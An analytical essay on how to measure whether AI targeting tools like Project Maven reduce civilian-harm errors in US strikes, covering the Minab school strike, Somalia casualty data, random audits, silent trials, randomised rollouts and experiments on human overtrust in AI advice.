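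Using Maven to check intelligence makes sense because software can compare thousands of entries with recent images and people can't. But Maven could rely on records copied from the DIA's entry and repeat the error. Staff who already trusted Maven too much might also look less carefully at a target once Maven had checked it. None of the reported changes is aimed at that problem, such as requiring an analyst to write down independent evidence of a building's current use.

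The database is still a weak point. Pentagon officials say Maven can't correct the military's authoritative intelligence records. If it flags a school, a person has to update the entry, or another unit that reads the database directly will still see a naval building. The failure to tell everyone who plans strikes about the Minab school was about seven years old when the missiles hit, and the published changes don't explain how an analyst who recognises a school can make sure they all find out.

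There is no public sign that anyone is measuring whether the changes work. The published account doesn't include the number of targets that Maven has flagged or staff have removed, the share of flags that proved correct, or error rates from before or after the changes. Some defence officials still worry that bad intelligence could cause another such strike. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan, told O'Connor that a military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse if it doesn't assess the results of operations involving AI.

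If no strike like the one in Minab happened again, that would be weak evidence that targeting had improved. In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that US forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets in Iran. With fewer targets left, they were less likely to hit a second school even if Central Command had changed nothing.

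## How the effect of AI on targeting errors could be measured

The most direct public evidence on whether Maven changed civilian harm comes from Somalia. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares alleged US strikes there in the two years before and the two years after Maven's computer vision arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the counts, which come from Airwars. The last row of the table is calculated from the first two.

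| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

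The rise in the share of harmful strikes could be chance. The published fractions correspond to about 9 harmful strikes out of 64 and 31 out of 153, or 14.1% and 20.3%. The usual test divides the difference by the variation that chance alone would produce:

z = (0.203 − 0.141) ÷ √(0.184 × 0.816 × (1/64 + 1/153)) ≈ 1.1

Here 0.184 is the rate for both periods together. Researchers normally want a z of at least 1.96. If the true rate had not changed, chance would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 28% of the time. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

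The rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* reports that for most of the Obama administration, US forces could target suspected members of al-Shabaab, the main insurgent group, only if they judged them a threat to the United States. Afterwards they could kill anyone they deemed a member. The Trump administration also loosened a rule that had required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Any of these changes could have raised the rate of harm even without new software.

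The looser rules came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period mixes strikes under both sets of rules. It would be fairer to compare strikes after Maven arrived only with those made under the looser rules before it arrived, but that leaves a baseline of a few dozen strikes at most. Iraq and Syria cannot serve as a comparison either, because Maven arrived there in the same month, as Shabibi notes.

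### How much the Somalia counts depend on the source

For its Somalia files, Airwars used internal military documents that journalists had obtained, as well as its usual public sources, according to The Intercept (2020). The number of civilian deaths it reports varies greatly with the standard of evidence. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 244 to 407 civilian deaths since 2007 if every local allegation is counted and 91 to 167 if only incidents rated "fair" or "confirmed" are counted, while the US military had accepted five deaths.

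The two minimums in the before-and-after comparison add up to 104 deaths in four years. That is more than the stricter minimum of 91 for the whole campaign, so the comparison probably includes reports that Airwars rates as weak or contested. For 2018, the timeline in Airwars' *Somalia* lists 45 air and drone strikes, with only 2 to 11 civilians reported killed.

Recorded harm also depends on who looks for it. In 2018, US Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia and found two credible, according to a military document obtained by The Intercept (2019). The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that Amnesty International then investigated just five strikes and found 14 civilian deaths. If journalists and researchers looked harder as the campaign grew, the recorded rate of harm would have risen even if the strikes were no more dangerous.

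Nobody outside the military knows which of the 153 later strikes used Maven, and special operators in Somalia disconnected an early version. Shabibi accepts that establishing AI's role in a large enough sample is "nigh impossible" without that information. The conclusion that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm fits the data, but the data don't show that Maven made each strike more dangerous. Maven might still have contributed to more deaths by helping US forces find more people to attack, which was one of its purposes.

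### The claim that AI prevents errors

There is even less evidence for the opposite claim. Asked about the Somalia comparison, a Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the published reply included no error rate.

*V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, an essay by the blogger benvanroo, estimates that a language model improves targeting accuracy by 5–8% and assumes that 3–5% of targeting decisions lead to civilian casualties. Together, these figures would mean about two to four fewer harmful incidents per 1,000 decisions. The 5–8% figure is an estimate from an earlier essay, not a test result, and benvanroo says it needs validation.

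Even if the model did reduce harm by 8%, strike records could hardly confirm it. A relative reduction of that size would lower a 5% harm rate to 4.6%, and detecting the change reliably would take about 45,000 strikes with the model and 45,000 without it. By comparison, US forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran.

The essay compares targeting with driverless cars. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer injury crashes than a human benchmark over 56.7 million miles. Injury crashes can be counted because the victim, the police and an insurer all have reasons to record them, and nobody disputes that they were crashes. An army would have to find its targeting errors before it could make a similar claim about targeting.

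### Random audits of struck targets

For a random audit, staff would draw strikes from the full strike log and send investigators to establish what each one hit. The investigators might visit the site, interview neighbours and check business records. They shouldn't know whether software recommended the target, because that could influence their judgement in doubtful cases. Afterwards, someone matches their findings to the audit log. The number of audits needed to estimate an error rate is:

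audits = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ margin²

For a rate of about 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, this gives 385. Comparing two groups of strikes takes more, especially if the difference is small:

| What the army wants to know | Audits needed |
|---|---|
| An error rate of about 10%, to within 3 points | 385 |
| Whether the rate fell from 10% to 5% | About 430 per group |
| Whether the rate fell from 10% to 8% | About 3,200 per group |
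| Whether the rate is below 1%, if the audits find no errors | 300 |

The middle two rows assume 80% power, so the study would detect a real fall of that size four times in five. The last row uses the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If *n* checks find no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. For example, a system that is wrong 1% of the time has a 5% chance of showing no errors in 300 audits. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* applies the same rule to claims that a drug is safe, and advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm.

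Audits on this scale are feasible in places investigators can reach. Khan and Gopal checked 103 strike sites in Iraq, more than a quarter of the 385, without access to the military's files.

To reduce the work, the army could check doubtful strikes more often than routine ones. Suppose it audits all 100 of its most doubtful strikes and finds 20 errors, then audits 90 of the other 900 and finds three. Each of those three errors represents ten, so the estimate is 20 + 30 = 50 errors in 1,000 strikes. The army has to choose the 90 at random, and the estimate depends heavily on the three errors found among them.

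The main ethical risk is to the people who help with the investigation. An armed group may punish a shopkeeper for speaking to an investigator, or residents may suspect that the investigators are choosing the next target. The army should therefore keep the findings out of its target folders and let people refuse to talk.

The biggest weakness is that investigators can't reach some strike sites. If they can reach only 70% of the sites, the army can sample 550 strikes to get 385 findings, but the larger sample doesn't remove the bias from the 165 missing sites.

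Audits alone also can't show that software caused a difference in error rates. If the software nominates mostly tanks in open desert while people nominate houses in towns, it can have the lower error rate even if it is worse at judging both. Comparing error rates within each type of target helps, but people may still keep the hardest houses for themselves, which would make the software look better than it is.

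### Audits of recommendations nobody acted on

Auditing rejected recommendations shows how accurate the software is before people correct it, and how much their corrections help. If the audit log includes them, staff can draw a random sample and establish what each building was at the time.

In the earlier example, commanders struck 1,000 of 2,000 recommended buildings, and 100 of those strikes were wrong. Suppose an audit of 385 rejected buildings finds that 154, or 40%, were civilian. Then about 400 of the 1,000 rejected recommendations were wrong. Adding the 100 wrong strikes gives about 500 errors in 2,000 recommendations, an error rate of about 25% for the software. People stopped about 400 of those errors. They also rejected about 600 real targets, though perhaps for good reasons, such as a school next door.

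The rejected buildings are still standing, but visiting a suspected rocket store is dangerous and may warn the people using it. It is also ethically fraught. If auditors find that a building really is a rocket store, the army will want to bomb it, and residents will then be right to see auditors as scouts. Auditors could rely on images and public records instead of visiting, but these may not show what is inside.

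The main weakness is that the audit covers only buildings the software flagged. To find missed targets such as the barn, auditors would have to sample places it didn't flag. If one building in 1,000 is a rocket store, a random sample of 385 buildings will probably contain none. Captured documents are a better source, but the army will have them for only some places.

### Replaying old cases

In a replay, analysts or software assess old target folders for which investigators have since established the right answer. The benvanroo essay proposes assessing old target packages with and without a language model and comparing how many stale entries and civilians each method finds. It suggests that CNA or RAND, both research organisations, could do this independently.

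The essay uses Minab as its example. A model might find a school in recent satellite pictures, a news article about its opening and a report on its enrolment, then return the target to a person for review. This is plausible, but software that flagged every target would get a perfect score on a test made up only of known mistakes.

A useful replay therefore needs correct targets too. Suppose the test has 1,000 folders, 100 of them for wrong targets. A checker flags 80 of the wrong targets but also 180 of the 900 correct ones, so fewer than a third of its flags are right. Replay can't show whether analysts would still take the flags seriously after a week.

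The folders have to contain exactly what the army knew at the time, with the original images and database entries. A language model trained on reports about Minab might identify the place from those reports instead of detecting the stale entry. Researchers can reduce this risk by using cases that never became public.

Replaying past cases puts nobody at new risk, although researchers should remove any names of witnesses and the dead from the files. The main weakness is that armies know whether the target was correct mainly for strikes that drew complaints, so the test will contain too many well-known mistakes and too few wrong targets that nobody reported. Random audits of strikes could supply a more representative set of cases.

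### Silent running beside human analysts

Hospitals often test medical software by running it on current patients' data while hiding its output from doctors. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes such a test in Britain's National Health Service. The software examined chest X-rays, and researchers reviewed the results afterwards. Radiologists and other clinicians could not see the results, so a software error could not affect a patient's care.

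An army could do the same with a new targeting model. Analysts would work as usual while the model scored the same candidates in the background. Researchers would log its scores and compare them with the findings of later audits. Unlike replay, this would test the model on new weather, new decoys and the gaps in each day's data.

A silent test can't show whether the model changes what people do. *High Time for Pathology AI* reports that silent tests in medicine can measure diagnostic accuracy but can't directly establish changes in workload. A targeting model might be right more often than the analysts in a silent test and still make their decisions worse once they could see its output, because they stopped checking. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* also reports that silent trials vary widely and that healthcare has no formal guidance for them, so an army would have no standard protocol to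 copy.

If the hidden model identifies a school an hour before a planned strike, researchers can't ethically ignore the warning to protect their experiment. Someone outside the strike team should see any warning about civilians and have the power to delay the attack. The model could then affect some strikes during the test, but the researchers can record each intervention and what the analysts had decided before it.

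It is largely too late for a silent trial of Maven as a whole, since all US combatant commands already use it. But the army could still run a new version or function silently first, including the inconsistency warnings Central Command added after Minab. *AI as an intervention* places silent trials and retrospective evaluation before randomised trials, which is a sensible order for targeting too.

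### Randomising who sees the advice

Researchers can measure the effect of advice by showing it in randomly chosen cases and hiding it in the rest. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. A risk assessment tool recommended cash bail or release without a deposit for each arrested person. The judge saw the recommendation in 948 cases and did not see it in 943.

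The judge agreed with the tool about 5.6 percentage points more often when its recommendation was visible, but did not make fewer errors. Following the tool automatically would generally have been worse. The review *Man and Machine* (2026) similarly concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. The result may not apply to targeting, because a judge with time to question someone in court may be harder to influence than an analyst with hundreds of targets.

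The method can compare total errors even though nobody knows the outcomes for targets the army leaves alone. Suppose an army randomly divides 2,000 candidate targets into two equal groups. Without the advice, commanders strike 500 and audits find 50 of them wrong. With it, they strike 520 and 40 are wrong. If each group contains R real targets, an unknown number, then:

errors without advice = 50 wrong strikes + (R − 450) missed targets = R − 400

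errors with advice = 40 wrong strikes + (R − 480) missed targets = R − 440

Random assignment makes R about the same in both groups, so it cancels out. The advice prevented about 40 errors, whatever R is. This total counts missing a rocket store and bombing a tyre dealer as equal errors, so the army should report the 10 fewer wrong strikes separately from the 30 fewer missed targets.

Hiding advice in randomly chosen cases is flawed because people carry habits from one case to the next. An analyst who gets good advice in the morning may check less carefully in the afternoon. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice dealt with such changes in behaviour. They propose randomising people instead of cases, so that some have the software throughout, some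 never have it, and the rest gain or lose it at different times. The software still records its recommendations while they are hidden.

The invented error rates below show what the staggered start and end dates add. They all come from the sixth month of a trial.

| Group | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Has never had the software | 10% |
| Gets it for the first time this month | 7% |
| Has had it since the first month | 12% |
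| Had it since the first month and has just lost it | 13% |

The software initially lowers the error rate by three points, so a one-month trial would have supported buying it. But long use adds five points, perhaps because analysts stop checking, so overall the error rate rises by two points. The analysts who lose the software do worse than those who never had it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* provides some evidence for this last effect. In that study, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed its advice.

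An army could introduce the software unit by unit in random order. It needs error rates from random audits in every unit, including those still waiting. It also needs more strikes than the earlier table suggests, because strikes by the same unit share analysts and databases. The usual correction multiplies the sample by:

1 + (strikes per unit − 1) × correlation within units

With 40 audited strikes per unit and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.95, so each group needs about 1,270 audits instead of 430, spread over 32 units. Wang and Baiocchi's method also assumes that the software stays the same during the trial and that one person's use of it doesn't affect another's decisions. These assumptions may not hold for Maven, because its developers have updated its algorithms every 90 days and analysts talk to each other.

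Random introduction raises the hardest ethical question of any of these designs, because the system being tested could affect whether civilians live or die, and they never agreed to the test. If the order of introduction would otherwise be arbitrary, choosing it at random adds no obvious risk. But an army would be wrong to withhold a check that it already had good reason to think prevented civilian deaths. The trial should have an independent monitor who can stop it, and no unit should lower its normal safeguards to take part.

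### Experiments on human reviewers

In simulated targeting, researchers can give people wrong advice without hurting anyone. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues showed participants eight images for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol on each marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory whether it showed enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

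The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, people in the first experiment (135 participants) changed their identification in 58% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. In the second experiment (423 participants), they changed it in 67% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, which is lower than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

*People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* reports a simpler experiment in which participants had to pick out a terrorist from a group. Nobody chose person C without advice, but 35% did after learning that an AI had chosen C.

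Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to answer, then got advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had taken the same test three years earlier.

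In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8% of the time and the public 18%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, about the same as the public. This figure is probably misleading. It is based on 516 trials, roughly the number of all easier trials in which cadets received AI advice, so it seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and had nothing to change. The study also can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

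People accepted bad advice much more readily in one of the two main experiments than in the other, probably because the tasks differed. Kahn's participants could compare the wings with a guide, while Holbrook's had only their memory of a flashing picture. An analyst deciding whether a closed warehouse holds tyres or rocket parts may be closer to the position of Holbrook's participants, whatever their training. West Point also trains its cadets in the use of AI, but the comparison can't show whether that training caused the difference in results.

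A more useful experiment would give working analysts realistic folders and an AI that is wrong about as often as the real one. Holbrook's robot was right only by chance, and people may trust an AI more when it is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate. If the AI were wrong in 10% of cases, 100 analysts reviewing 50 cases each would see 500 wrong recommendations in total.

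The experiment should also last for weeks and delay some of the results, as war does. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) describes a game that could serve as a starting point. Players take advice from separate AIs for attack and defence and have 30 seconds for each decision.

The main weakness of an experiment is that analysts who know they are in one may check more carefully than usual. An army could instead hide test cases in analysts' ordinary work, just as airport software adds pictures of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. A fake target could end up on a real target list, so the system would have to block any strike on it automatically. Analysts should know that such tests exist, and commanders shouldn't use individual results to punish them.

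### Measures to fix in advance

Researchers should choose a study's main measure before seeing the results. With 20 independent measures and no real effect on any of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A contractor that hadn't chosen a main measure in advance could report whichever one had improved, such as review time or the number of injuries.

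The main measure should be the share of struck targets that random audits find misidentified. The plan should define misidentification and AI use, and specify how to treat sites that nobody could check. It should also track the total number of wrong strikes. If AI lets an army carry out 2,000 strikes instead of 1,000 while the error rate falls from 10% to 6%, wrong strikes rise from 100 to 120. The benvanroo essay acknowledges this possibility and recommends measuring the rate and the total together.

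Civilian deaths matter most morally, but they make a poor main measure for a small study. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) covers two attacks that account for over nine-tenths of the 153 deaths the Pentagon acknowledged for 2025. Without those attacks, the year's death count would have been less than a tenth as high, even with no change in how US forces chose their other targets. The number of strikes that harm civilians is steadier, so a study should report deaths but not judge the software mainly by them.

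Researchers should also report missed targets and how many correct targets the checks delay, since an army can eliminate wrong strikes by never striking. They should decide in advance whether to compare cities with villages, or planned strikes with urgent ones, and make sure each group is large enough to compare. The army can publish the study plan even if the results must stay secret for a while, so outsiders can later check whether the army changed the question.

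### Independent access to secret data

Field investigators can audit a strike without seeing secret intelligence, as long as they know where and when it happened. The holder of the secret data could give them a list of sites and dates without revealing which strikes involved AI, and they would return a finding for each. The holder would then match the findings to the logs. Neither side could easily manipulate the result alone if the investigators kept a dated copy of their findings and an outside body checked that the original list was complete.

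CNA and RAND have the expertise to hold the data, but they depend heavily on government contracts. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand records but is part of the department. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, is more independent and has staff with security clearances, though it would need specialists in machine learning and targeting. The office could reasonably control the data and the published totals while CNA or RAND did the technical work.

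Outside statisticians could also send in their analysis code without seeing the records. Staff would run it on a secure computer and release only results that cover enough strikes that no single one can be identified. Delaying the release by several months would protect current operations. The law should set these rules and give the data holder the right to publish, because a commander who can veto each result will be tempted to block the unfavorable ones.

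### What outsiders can do without secret data

Outside groups can already record harm strike by strike and compare their records with official reports. Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, argues that the Pentagon's 2025 report leaves dozens of victims unaccounted for. Airwars could publish monthly counts for Somalia at each standard of evidence, so others could test whether the rise began with the new rules or with Maven. It could also draw a random sample of declared US strikes there and investigate each equally thoroughly.

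Researchers can test commercial language models in simulated wars. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) proposes counting how often a model chooses civilian targets and targets with both civilian and military uses. It also measures the average and highest number of civilian casualties the model accepts. Poor results would be a good reason to keep a model out of targeting, but the test wouldn't show how the model behaves inside Maven, where it would have different instructions and might be given an outdated database entry.

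Researchers could come closer with a public replay set of old satellite pictures. It would include buildings that later changed use, such as barracks that became schools and factories that became shops, along with buildings that stayed military. Researchers could then measure how often models or volunteer analysts notice the change when given an outdated label for each building. This needs no classified information and can include places that have never been in the news. Researchers could also measure how often a model notices a new wall or a playground, which matters for the checks Central Command has introduced.
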